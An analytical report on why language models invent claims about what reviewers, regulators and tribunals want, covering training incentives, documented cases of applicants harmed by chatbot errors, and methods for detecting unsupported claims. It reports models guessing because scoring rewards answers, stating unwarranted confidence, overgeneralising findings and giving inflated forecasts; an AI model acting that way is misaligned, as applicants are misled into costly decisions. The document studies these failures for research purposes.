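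This shows that the incentive exists. Showing that it causes hallucination would require training copies of the same model under different scoring rules and comparing them, which Kalai and colleagues did not do. Developers can evidently resist the incentive, since GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports that when 57 models were given invented microbe names and allowed to answer "NA" for unknown species, the share of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%. Models that compete on much the same benchmarks can therefore behave very differently.

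The link to claims about gatekeepers is also indirect. Benchmark writers choose questions they can mark, so they would rarely include one about how reviewers feel about a fourth aim, and no score rewards inventing an answer to it. The model would have to carry a habit of answering over from exam questions to advice, which seems likely but is untested. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a search agent that finds nothing useful still scores better on average by guessing.

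One example in the Nature paper comes close to an invented behavioural claim. When asked what PGGB stands for, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each made up an expansion. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT presented its version as "one of the most common meanings", and Claude wrote that PGGB "most commonly stands for" an investment fund. Both models thus invented a claim about how people use the abbreviation, as well as a meaning for it. Marking the answers right or wrong would catch the false expansion but would not single out the claim about usage.

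### Training on what people prefer

Developers also train models on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they choose. Suppose a rater sees two replies to the biologist with the four-aim draft. One is "Reviewers dislike proposals with more than three aims, so cut the fourth." The other is "I have no good evidence on how reviewers react to a fourth aim." The first sounds like an expert and gives her something to do. Few raters have sat on a study section, and even one who had could report only a personal impression.

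A rater can check a wrong page limit in a minute, so preference training has some way to correct errors about written rules. It has almost no way to correct invented claims about what a journal or panel prefers, which makes it a more natural explanation for those claims than for errors about rules.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of training affects confidence. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, now an old model. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Preference training is usually a form of reinforcement learning. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, cite studies in which preference training made models express unwarranted confidence or hedge less. They suggest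 that raters may mark down cautious or complicated answers, but they did not test this.

The same training can also reduce hallucinations, including common misconceptions, as it did in work cited by Kalai and colleagues. So the effect probably depends on what raters know and what the developer tells them to reward. A company that told its raters to prefer "I have no evidence on that" to a confident tip might well get a more cautious model.

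### Reasons that follow the advice

"Reviewers want this" may also be a justification for advice the model would have given anyway. People often do this too. An editor bored by long introductions, for example, may tell a writer that "readers" prefer short ones.

A model that has read the biologist's draft may have a decent basis for the judgement that four aims are too much work for the budget. It could present this judgement as its own. If it writes "reviewers dislike proposals with more than three aims" instead, it turns an opinion about one draft into a claim about thousands of reviewers.

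This explanation is conjecture for claims about gatekeepers, but a simple experiment could test it. A researcher could give a model the same draft many times and, in half of the conversations, mention that the biologist's supervisor is attached to the fourth aim. The supervisor's wishes are not evidence of what NIH reviewers like. If mentioning them leads the model to recommend keeping the aim and to add that reviewers reward ambition, its advice is shaping its claim about reviewers. If the advice changes but the claim about reviewers stays the same, the claim probably has another source, such as folklore.

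### How one reviewer becomes "reviewers"

Many invented preferences are generics, and people accept generics on surprisingly little evidence. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on this by Cimpian and others (2010). Some participants read a sentence about an invented animal, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what share of lorches have them. Their estimates averaged about 95%. Other participants were told that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches had purple feathers, and judged whether the same sentence was true. The percentages at which they judged it true averaged about 70%.

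The second figure makes people's standards look stricter than they were, because it averages all the levels at which they accepted the sentence. Someone who accepted it at all five levels, even at 10%, would average 50%, and someone who accepted it from 50% upwards would average 70%. A speaker can therefore assert a generic when half of a group fits it, and listeners will take it to cover nearly everyone. Sentences with "most" showed no such gap.

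Cella and colleagues found a gap of the same size for invented groups of people, in four studies with 665 participants. The effect could be weaker for reviewers, because they are a real group and an applicant may know that they vary. Generics also mislead because they convey lasting qualities, according to *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*. "Reviewers dislike a fourth aim" sounds like a permanent trait, even if it began as one panel's complaint years ago.

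How common a trait is matters less if it sets the group apart. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, use a formula that Ryu and others (2022) fitted to people's ratings of generics such as "Ducks lay eggs":

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable people find the sentence, from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). P is the percentage of the group they expect to have the trait. C is how strongly the trait points to that group, also from −3 to +3.

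Suppose only 20% of reviewers dislike a fourth aim. Hardly anyone except reviewers cares about the number of aims, so C might be 2. The formula then gives A = 0.91, and people would tend to accept the sentence. If disliking a fourth aim didn't help identify reviewers (C = 0), the same 20% would give A = −1.01, and people would tend to reject it. These inputs are invented, and Ryu and others didn't ask about reviewers, but the example shows how people can mistake a minority's preference for a fact about the whole group.

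Abassy and colleagues found that twelve models combine the two factors much as people do, though less clearly. The most important influence was whether the model judged the statement to be factually true. That should help with well-documented subjects, but a model's judgment of what is true about reviewers' tastes presumably comes from the same advice columns as the claim itself. The experiments measured how models rate generics written by someone else, and a model could be stricter or laxer about the ones it writes.

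*When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* sets out the hypothesis that people accept generics about dangers more readily because missing a real danger does more harm than avoiding something harmless. Unlike people, the models were almost unaffected by how striking a trait was. But applicants may still pass on warnings more readily than reassurances, since ignoring a true warning could lose them the grant. Warnings would then already be over-represented in the text that models learn from.

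Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people how broadly scientific generics such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" apply and how credible they are. They put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 50 sets of chats each. Laypeople gave higher ratings than most scientists did, and the models gave higher ratings than laypeople. The researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings.

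*Generics in science communication* reports that participants overall found generics less credible than the same findings in the past tense. This is some evidence against the theory about human raters, because if raters generally distrust sweeping statements, preference training should discourage models from making them. Raters may judge advice differently, because a past-tense answer such as "one panel objected to a fourth aim in 2015" gives an applicant less to act on.

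### Lost qualifiers in summaries

Models also turn narrow findings into generic claims when they summarise. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it made a generic claim, used the present tense or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. When the models were simply asked for a summary, the number rose to 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3.

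The most common change was from a statement with a quantity to a generic statement. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes on specified treatments. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. For full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human experts' summaries. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with a plain request, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with that instruction.

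These models are now old, and the measure is rough because it counts a change from "reduced" to "reduces" as a generalisation. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not check whether the broader claims were justified. They suspect that preference training is a cause of the generalisations, noting that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, generalised 21 percentage points more often than the original abstracts, compared with 45 for ChatGPT-4o. This is weak evidence, because Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were finished products and generalised 11 and 20 points more often than the abstracts.

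The same habit could easily produce an invented preference. For example, a model could turn the former NIH panel chair's complaint about rehashed projects into "reviewers dislike follow-up projects." The complaint is real evidence, but the model would have left out that it came from one person. Researchers could measure this directly by giving models the remarks of a few named reviewers and counting how often the models restate them as claims about reviewers in general.

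### Wrong fees and invented tastes

The causes don't fit both kinds of error equally well. The two right-hand columns are judgements, since the evidence comes from other subjects:

| Cause | Evidence so far | Wrong procedural facts | Invented preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folklore in training text | Models repeat popular misconceptions | Weak fit, apart from outdated pages | Strong fit |
| Facts too rare to learn | Proof for idealised facts such as birthdays | Strong fit | Weak fit, as there is often no known fact to learn |
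| Scoring that rewards guessing | Proof of the incentive, results on trivia | Strong fit | Moderate fit, if the habit carries over to advice |
| Preference training | Some effects on confidence and hedging | Moderate fit, as raters can check | Good fit, as raters can't check |
| Justifying advice already chosen | Conjecture | Weak fit | Plausible |
| Overgeneralising | Summaries of research | Moderate fit, as when a model applies one nation's rule to another | Strong fit |

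A model that gives a wrong fee most likely never learned the figure, didn't look it up and guessed. When a model invents a preference, it most likely repeated a common tip or exaggerated a real remark, and little prompted it to add that the evidence was thin. Scoring models in ways that reward guessing may contribute to both errors.

These two explanations predict different patterns of error. If a model never learned a fact, its guesses should vary from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek's three birthdays did. If it is repeating folklore, its answers should be stable, and other models should give the same ones. In Innolitics' test of FDA advice, all 22 models missed some of the same questions, which is consistent with folklore but could also result from an unusual answer key. A cleaner test would be to turn web search off and ask several models, many times each, for a small county's permit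 fee and for reviewers' opinion of a fourth aim in a grant proposal. If the fees vary but the opinions agree, the first error probably comes from the rarity of the fact and the second from shared advice. If the opinions vary too, folklore explains less than it seems to, and the models are more likely inventing reviewers' preferences each time.

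## What happens to applicants who act on them?

Applicants who acted on wrong answers from AI models have missed filing deadlines and flights, and one had to pay part of an opponent's legal costs. The documented cases all involve written rules, procedural facts or legal advice, not invented preferences. The lack of cases about invented preferences is only weak evidence that they do no harm, because a scientist who cuts a proposal to please imaginary reviewers, or who never applies, leaves no record for a tribunal or journalist to find.

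### A filing address that did not exist

SafeWork NSW, the workplace safety regulator in the Australian state of New South Wales, issued notices seizing $80,000 worth of imported fireworks from Inland Fireworks, a business in the town of Parkes (all amounts in Australian cases are in Australian dollars). The company could ask a tribunal, the NSW Industrial Relations Commission, to review the notices, and it asked ChatGPT how to lodge the application. ChatGPT gave it an email address that does not exist, according to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), an incident register entry based on an ABC News report.

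The company sent its application to that address on 3 December, a day before the deadline, and received no notice that delivery had failed. The year was presumably 2025, since ABC reported the outcome in early December 2026. The company later asked the tribunal either to treat the application as valid or to allow more time. Commissioner Julian Arndt refused both requests and called the case a fairly straightforward demonstration of the risk of relying on a chatbot "without sufficient verification". The company will lose the fireworks and faces an estimated bill of more than $100,000 for destroying them.

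ABC's headline put the loss at $180,000, the sum of the two figures. But the company might have lost the review anyway, so the wrong address only deprived it of a chance of winning. If that chance was 30%, for example, the error cost the company about $54,000 on average.

An email address is a procedural fact that an applicant can check on the tribunal's website in a minute. Inland Fireworks could also have caught the mistake by applying a week earlier and asking for a receipt.

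### Two trips that ended at the airport

Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, missed a conference in March 2025 because ChatGPT got a written rule wrong. It told him he did not need a visa for Chile, but he did, and he was stranded at an airport, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry's summary is AI-generated.

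The second case is less clear-cut. In August 2025 two Spanish influencers, Mery Caldass and Alejandro Cid, set off for Puerto Rico to see the singer Bad Bunny. NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport* reports that ChatGPT had told them they needed no visa, but airline staff refused to let them board without an ESTA. Puerto Rico is a US territory. The Department of Homeland Security's *Electronic System for Travel Authorization (ESTA)* explains that visitors who can enter the United States without a visa must get this online authorisation before they fly.

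By Caldass's account, she asked ChatGPT about a visa and it "said no". The Olive Press' *Don't trust ChatGPT* (2025) points out that this answer was true, but the model had left out a second written rule, the ESTA requirement. If the visa was her whole question, the model answered it correctly, although a travel agent would surely have mentioned the ESTA.

### Two claims at the Fair Work Commission

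The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, hears many people who have no lawyer. *Mr Branden Deysel v Electra Lift Co* (2025) concerns a man who resigned in October 2022 and later brought a claim over his departure. The law allows 21 days, and the tribunal put the delay at 919 days. ChatGPT didn't cause the delay, which Deysel blamed on not knowing his rights and on fear of retaliation.

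ChatGPT had told Deysel that his former employer had breached various legal obligations, and had suggested several legal actions, including this one. Deputy President Tony Slevin wrote, "I can see no basis for this advice." That comes close to an official finding that a model's claim was ungrounded, but the claim was about whether the employer had broken written rules, not about how the tribunal behaves. ChatGPT had also advised Deysel to consult a lawyer or a union, and he did not. Slevin counted Deysel's reliance on ChatGPT against giving him more time, but Byrnes, who analysed the decision for human resources staff, thinks this reliance wasn't decisive because the case had so many other problems.

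The outcome of the second claim depended on the date the employer gave notice. An employee generally needs six months' service by that date to claim unfair dismissal. Sadnan Khan started work at the supermarket chain Aldi on 29 September 2025, and Aldi gave him notice on 26 March 2026, three days too early for him to qualify. Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* reports that his AI-drafted submissions counted his service into April, when the dismissal took effect.

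This error concerned a written rule, and the tribunal itself corrected it. Tribunal staff raised the problem within two days of filing. Shortly before the hearing, the member deciding the case wrote to Khan twice and quoted the relevant law in plain English. According to a summary by the law firm Hall & Wilcox, *Self-represented litigant makes an AI-generated claim* (2026), Khan filed more AI-drafted submissions that did not address the point, then conceded at the hearing that he was ineligible. The tribunal ordered him to pay $1,230 towards Aldi's costs, although each side normally pays its own.

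Khan had emails stating the correct rule but didn't use it. Perhaps he never showed the emails to the AI tool, or the tool kept generating arguments for his side even after he did.

The tribunal has also complained about forecasts, which are closer to claims about its own behaviour. Lawyers Weekly reports its view that AI tools can give people unrealistically optimistic predictions of their chances and likely compensation. Information Age's *AI Floods Fair Work Claims* (2026) reports that the tribunal's president, Adam Hatcher, tested ChatGPT on a case that had no reasonable prospects, and it forecast a payment of up to $40,000. One trial by an interested party can't show how often this happens, but it is an example of what an applicant might see just before deciding to file.

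### Four routes to harm

A bad claim about a gatekeeper can hurt an applicant in at least four ways. The cases above all belong to the first row of this table, and the examples in the other rows are invented:

| Route | Example | What others can see |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection or a missed deadline | A company emails its application to an address that does not exist | A late application and a ruling |
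| Over-compliance (costly work that the gatekeeper never required) | A psychologist pays for a legal review because a model told her that ethics boards expect one | An approved study |
| Not applying | A librarian reads that a foundation "only really funds universities" and gives up | Nothing |
| Reshaping the work for an imagined reviewer | The biologist deletes her fourth aim | A proposal with three aims |

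Wrong procedural facts mostly cause the first kind of harm. An invented preference can cause any of the four, but the last three seem especially likely because it gives people a reason to do more, give up or change their plans.

Over-compliance is hard to spot because the application often succeeds. The ethics board approves the psychologist's study, and nobody on the board has reason to tell her that the legal review was unnecessary. She may well conclude that it helped. If she then recommends a legal review in a blog post, she is sincerely repeating a model's invention, and her post joins the informal advice that later models learn from.

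People who decide not to apply are even harder to find, because a foundation can count its rejections but has no record of those who only considered applying. When applicants revise their work to fit an invented preference, the panel sees only the revised version.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The travel stories are known because the people in them had audiences. Pollard described his ordeal on social media, and Ross tells a similar story about himself on a travel website, in *I Trusted AI for Visa Advice and Was Denied Boarding*. The Spanish couple are influencers whose video drew more than 6.1 million views. A retired couple who missed the same flight would probably have told their family and bought new tickets. The legal cases are known because tribunals give written reasons for their decisions.

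A made-up example shows how much this could skew the known cases. Suppose that models mislead 1,000 applicants, 100 with wrong filing details and 900 with invented preferences. If one in 20 of the filing errors appears in a published ruling or a news story, but only one in 1,000 of the invented preferences does, the public will hear of five filing errors and about one invented preference. Filing errors would then seem five times as common as invented preferences, when they are really one-ninth as common.

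The cases also can't show how risky it is to ask a model. In *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily* (2026), a transcript from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), an assistant minister describes a survey of 2,000 Australians aged 18 to 30, a third of whom used AI to plan overseas travel. The only mishap the minister mentions appears to be Pollard's, from the year before. Serious errors may be rare, or most people who suffer one may not report it.

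### People who give up, and people who file too readily

Some evidence about withdrawal from before AI comes from the same Australian tribunal. HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* (2026) describes research that the Fair Work Commission commissioned in February 2026 into why its caseload had grown so fast. The consultants interviewed 18 people and surveyed 408 applicants and 211 respondents (the other side in a case, usually employers). About 40% of the applicants had used AI to prepare or manage their case.

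Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) reports research supporting the idea that AI lowers administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers that had led some people to abandon a claim before lodging it. Those people left no record of giving up, and some of them presumably had good claims. The barriers weren't necessarily mistaken beliefs about the tribunal, since a long form can put off even someone who understands the rules.

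The same research found that AI gave applicants more confidence to proceed by setting out the steps and assessing their prospects. AI also directed some people who could not claim unfair dismissal towards a different type of claim. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026) reports that AI has the most influence when people are deciding whether to apply.

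For workplace claims, then, models seem to encourage more people than they discourage. But a survey of applicants can't confirm this, because it leaves out anyone who decided not to apply because of a model's answer. The balance could also differ for grants or journals. A model may agree with an aggrieved user who asks "Do I have a case?" but produce a long list of things that reviewers supposedly dislike when asked to find weaknesses in a proposal.

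There is less evidence on over-compliance. Innolitics estimates what following cautious FDA advice could cost a company, but these estimates don't record what companies did. An ethics board could collect better evidence fairly easily. Before researchers submit, it could ask them what they think the board requires and where they got the idea, then compare their answers with its written rules and past decisions. Beliefs that match neither would be possible cases of over-compliance, and the board could check whether researchers who consulted a model held more of them.

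### Who pays for the mistake?

When a general-purpose chatbot is wrong, the user usually bears the loss. Inland Fireworks and Khan both learned that a tribunal would hold them responsible for what they filed. The Fair Work Commission has since written this responsibility into its procedures. From 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a case must disclose that and check that the contents are correct. Hall & Wilcox note that a person must do the checking, because the Commission does not accept one AI tool's verification of another's output. This rule is sensible because different models often make the same mistake.

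An institution's own chatbot is another matter. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. As PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts, it told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada did not allow retroactive claims and refused to pay. Here the airline was the gatekeeper, and its chatbot had misstated one of its written rules. (ChatGPT came out only at the end of that month, so this chatbot was probably a simpler system.)

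Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims body in British Columbia and won. In Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, explains this type of claim, which had five parts:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. What the chatbot told him was untrue or misleading.
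3. The airline had been negligent in letting it happen.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer.
5. He lost money as a result.

Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but pointed out that the same message linked to the correct policy. It also suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was "responsible for all the information on its website", as GZERO Media quotes him, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The airline had to pay a little over C$800, including interest and fees.

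Moffatt had a link to the correct rule and still won, while Inland Fireworks lost partly because it had not checked. The two rulings are consistent because Moffatt sought payment from the party that had misinformed him, whereas Inland Fireworks asked a tribunal to excuse a mistake the tribunal had done nothing to cause. Neither ruling settles whether OpenAI would owe anything to a user who sued it. Such a user would probably struggle with the first and fourth parts of the test, since OpenAI doesn't run the tribunal or set its rules, and a court might well think the user should have checked.

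Moffatt's victory may not help people who deal with public bodies. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a government often can't honour a wrong answer the way an airline can. For example, reporters at The Markup found in 2024 that New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. The city could not have honoured that answer, because the tips belong to the workers.

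People can also lose out by relying on wrong answers from human officials. In Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990), a former Navy welder had lost six months of disability benefits after Navy staff gave him outdated advice about how much he could earn. The US Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that an official's mistake could not entitle him to money that the statute did not allow. The same reasoning would apply to wrong advice from a chatbot.

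Liability is unlikely to help anyone who acts on an invented preference. Suppose a funder's own chatbot told the biologist that reviewers dislike a fourth aim. To win a case like Moffatt's, she would have to prove that the statement was untrue or misleading and that she was denied the grant because she followed it. She might prove the first if the funder had no evidence for the claim, but she could hardly prove the second, because most applications fail anyway.

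### Applicants with nobody else to ask

Imperfect advice can still be better than none. On 12 August 2026 the Fair Work Commission ruled that Baker, a casual academic who taught computing at Macquarie University, should count as a part-time employee. He represented himself and used AI tools to help prepare his submissions. Dynamic Business suggests that AI helped him see that he had a case and present it in a usable form, and notes that the legal test was fairly conventional. A good lawyer would presumably have done the same, but Baker might not have hired one.

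How people use the tools seems to matter. The research for the Commission described careful users, who cross-check the answers and ask the tool to argue against their own case, and dependent users, who accept fluent answers at face value. Dependent users were more likely to bring weak claims, expect inflated settlements and cite cases that don't exist. That doesn't prove that careful habits produce better claims, because people with stronger cases may be more careful to begin with.

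This help also creates work and expense for other people. The tribunal's workload grew by more than 70% in three years, and Hatcher attributes most of the increase to AI. One employer reported a nearly tenfold rise in contested dismissals since early 2024, and some companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars defending speculative or hallucinated claims, according to Hall & Wilcox. The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* mentions similar patterns at New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority. But the larger caseload has some benefit if it includes good claims that people would once have abandoned. The tribunal could check this by comparing the success rates of similar claims with and without AI help.

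Whether a model's help is worth having also depends on what the applicant would otherwise have done. Inland Fireworks could have looked up the address itself, so asking ChatGPT saved it little effort and exposed it to a large loss. Baker had to apply a multi-part legal test to his own job, which is much harder to do from a web page.

Advice about preferences is a harder case. A scientist at a well-connected university can ask a colleague who has sat on the panel, while a newcomer at a small college may have only the model. If the common tips are mostly sound, the model gives her some of what the insider already knows. But unlike the insider, she can't recognise a bad tip and ignore it. Invented preferences may therefore harm newcomers the most, even though they also gain the most from the rest of the model's help.

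## Can a model detect that it has no basis for a claim?

Researchers can often tell when a model is unsure of an answer, but they have much more trouble detecting a confident claim that has no basis. Most detection methods measure uncertainty, and a model that has learned a common tip may show none. Comparing the claim with documents works better, as long as the documents contain more than unsourced advice. Nobody appears to have tested these methods on claims about what regulators, journals or grant panels want, so how they would perform on such claims is an inference.

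Suppose a start-up has built software that extracts data from medical records. The company asks a model who may check the results before it applies to FDA. The model has no documents and doesn't search, but it replies, "The agency expects licensed clinicians." The case resembles one in Innolitics' test, in which FDA had objected to unlicensed checkers. That objection is weak evidence of what the agency expects in general, because FDA made it to one client.

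### Being unsure and having no source

Turkish speakers choose verb endings partly according to whether they saw an event themselves or only inferred it or heard about it. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, whose claims can rest on text in the prompt, a retrieved document, memory, an inference or nothing.

Confidence in a claim is separate from having a source for it. A consultant who has seen the FDA raise an objection once has a source, but should be unsure whether it will happen again. A model trained on fifty blogs that repeat the same tip may have high confidence in it but be unable to cite a source. A start-up deciding whether to hire clinicians would want to know both that the model is 60% sure and that it has no source.

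Models struggle even with the simpler task of telling a question that has no single answer from one that is too hard for them. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tested 18 models and found that even the best did this unreliably, and that models that reason at length before answering were often worse. According to *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025), models tend to attribute uncertainty to ambiguity in the question and seldom to their own lack of ability. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that no single way of measuring uncertainty works for all its causes.

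### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest method is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. In a variant called P(True), an evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability that the model gives to "true".

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 100 trivia questions with two families of models. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Confidence stated with the answer scored 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, which is very good, although the two models made only 17 errors between them. Rewording the request without changing its meaning shifted the confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average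 and moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% cut-off.

If the start-up asks, the model might say that it is 85% sure about the clinicians. A model's confidence has a decent chance of tracking the truth on trivia questions, because the answers are well documented. For a claim about what FDA's staff expect, the number may reflect little more than how familiar the sentence is. It is also likely to be too high. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which every model's stated confidence exceeded its accuracy. Even if the 85% were well calibrated, the start-up wouldn't know from it whether any document supports the claim.

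### Asking the same question ten times

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. A simplified version, which they found works about as well as the full one, goes like this:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with the usual randomness in its choice of words.
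2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "licensed clinicians" and "clinicians who hold a licence" form one group.
3. Work out the share p of the answers in each group, and add up −p × ln p over the groups. The total is the semantic entropy.

A developer might ask a model ten times for a small county's permit fee and get $50 four times, $75 three times, $100 twice and $120 once. The entropy of those answers is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23, or 1.28, on a scale from 0, when all ten agree, to 2.30, when all ten differ. The model evidently hasn't learned the fee, and the developer could have it abstain.

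Suppose a model is asked ten times who must check the extracted data. If all ten answers are "licensed clinicians", there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1, which is 0. Ten matching answers about the capital of France would also score 0, so agreement among the answers doesn't show that the model has a basis for the claim.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method, semantic entropy, targets arbitrary errors and doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong because it learned a common misconception. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, all now old, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True). It should therefore be useful for detecting invented fees, deadlines and filing addresses.

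Errors that a model repeats consistently are common enough to matter. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, three extra answers all agreed with the wrong answer in six of the 17 errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) notes that models are very good at "steadfastly" repeating the same wrong response. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents hallucinations with high certainty and low semantic entropy even on questions where the model had the right knowledge. Asking other models may not help either, since all 22 models in Innolitics' test missed the same 31 questions.

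Sampling could still catch some folklore. On Innolitics' version of the clinician question, the models' answers split between redoing the work with clinicians and asking FDA. If one model's answers also split, say six to four, the entropy would be 0.67 and the start-up would get a warning. But the method can also raise false alarms. In one case Farquhar and colleagues describe, it counted answers as disagreeing because some gave a full date and others only the year. "Licensed clinicians" and "licensed physicians" could cause the same mistake.

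### Looking inside the model

Before it produces each word, a language model computes thousands of internal numbers. Researchers can record these numbers and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read something from them. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, built probes for correctness roughly as follows:

1. Feed the model many questions, each with a right answer and a wrong one.
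2. Record the internal numbers at the end of each answer.
3. Average them separately for the right and the wrong answers.
4. Judge a new answer by which of the two averages it is closer to.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, semantic entropy scored an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.60 across the four models used to compare methods, little better than guessing. Probes scored 0.80 to 0.94. A model can therefore repeat a myth fluently even when its internal state distinguishes the myth from the truth. On ordinary questions, the probes had no clear advantage over P(True).

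That sounds promising for the clinician claim, but the myths in TruthfulQA have well-documented corrections, which were probably in the models' training data. Perhaps nobody has ever written the correction to the clinician claim, that FDA accepts unlicensed checkers. If so, the model has learned only the claim, and a probe may find nothing to distinguish it from.

Probes also need labelled examples of the right kind. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone and applied it to three other sets of questions, it scored between 0.39 and 0.66. Training on several sets at once raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models trained to follow instructions. A probe for claims about gatekeepers would need a few hundred such claims already established as true or false, and no such collection seems to exist. Applicants couldn't use such a probe on a commercial chatbot anyway, because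 the developer doesn't show them the model's internal numbers.

Another kind of probe tests for missing evidence, which is closer to what the start-up needs. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, made 1,404 matched pairs of test cases from simulated physics videos. In each pair, one video shows enough to answer a question and the other doesn't, for example because a wall hides the outcome or the clip stops too early. The sixteen models tested often answered even when the evidence was missing, and most of the unsupported answers that the researchers classified described things that were not in the video. Yet a probe could predict from one model's internal numbers whether a question was answerable, with an AUROC of up to 0.91.

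The models abstained more often when told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Gemini 3.1 Pro's abstention rate rose from 30% to 83% on unanswerable cases, but only from 1.5% to 4.2% on answerable ones. So the model could often tell that evidence was missing, but mostly didn't act on this until it was told to. In these tests, though, the evidence was always missing from a video the model had just received. A model answering from memory has no comparable record to inspect, because training doesn't leave it with a list of where each claim came from.

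### Checking the claim against documents

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on questions about citations, a measure based on the model's own uncertainty shows less uncertainty for wrong answers than for right ones. It concludes that such questions need an outside lookup. The same is probably true of any claim that depends on a source.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, describe a system that does such a check for scientific claims:

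1. A language model splits the claim into conditions and marks the critical ones, without which the claim fails.
2. A smaller model compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence, and estimates how likely the sentence is to imply or contradict it.
3. Each condition gets one of three labels: supported, contradicted or missing.
4. The system accepts the claim if all critical conditions have support, and rejects it if any faces a contradiction. Otherwise the verdict is "not enough information".
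5. The system withholds any verdict whose confidence score falls below a chosen threshold.

"The agency expects licensed clinicians" might split into three critical conditions: FDA has asked for licensed checkers, the request concerned extracted data, and FDA makes this request as a general practice. Suppose the only evidence is FDA's objection to one company. That evidence supports the first two conditions, but support for the third is missing, so the verdict is "not enough information", which is correct. The start-up can also see from the labels which part of the claim lacks evidence, which it couldn't learn from a confidence score or an entropy.

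Small design choices could undo this result. For yes-or-no questions, Abdaljalil and colleagues use a looser rule, under which the answer is "yes" if evidence supports at least one critical condition and contradicts none of the others. If the start-up asked "Does FDA expect licensed clinicians?", the same single objection would produce a "yes". The confidence score wouldn't reveal the error, because it depends only on the condition with the clearest evidence.

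Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. Withholding the least confident verdicts substantially reduced errors, while the choice of model affected accuracy only modestly.

Folklore can pass this kind of check. Suppose a search turns up a consultant's blog post with the sentence "FDA generally expects licensed clinicians to check extracted data." All three conditions now have support and the claim passes, because the system compares the meanings of sentences and doesn't check what the consultant's statement is based on. To catch the problem, it would have to look for the blog post's own evidence, such as a guidance document, a count of past decisions or a named case. That seems feasible, but there appears to be no published test of it on advice about gatekeepers.

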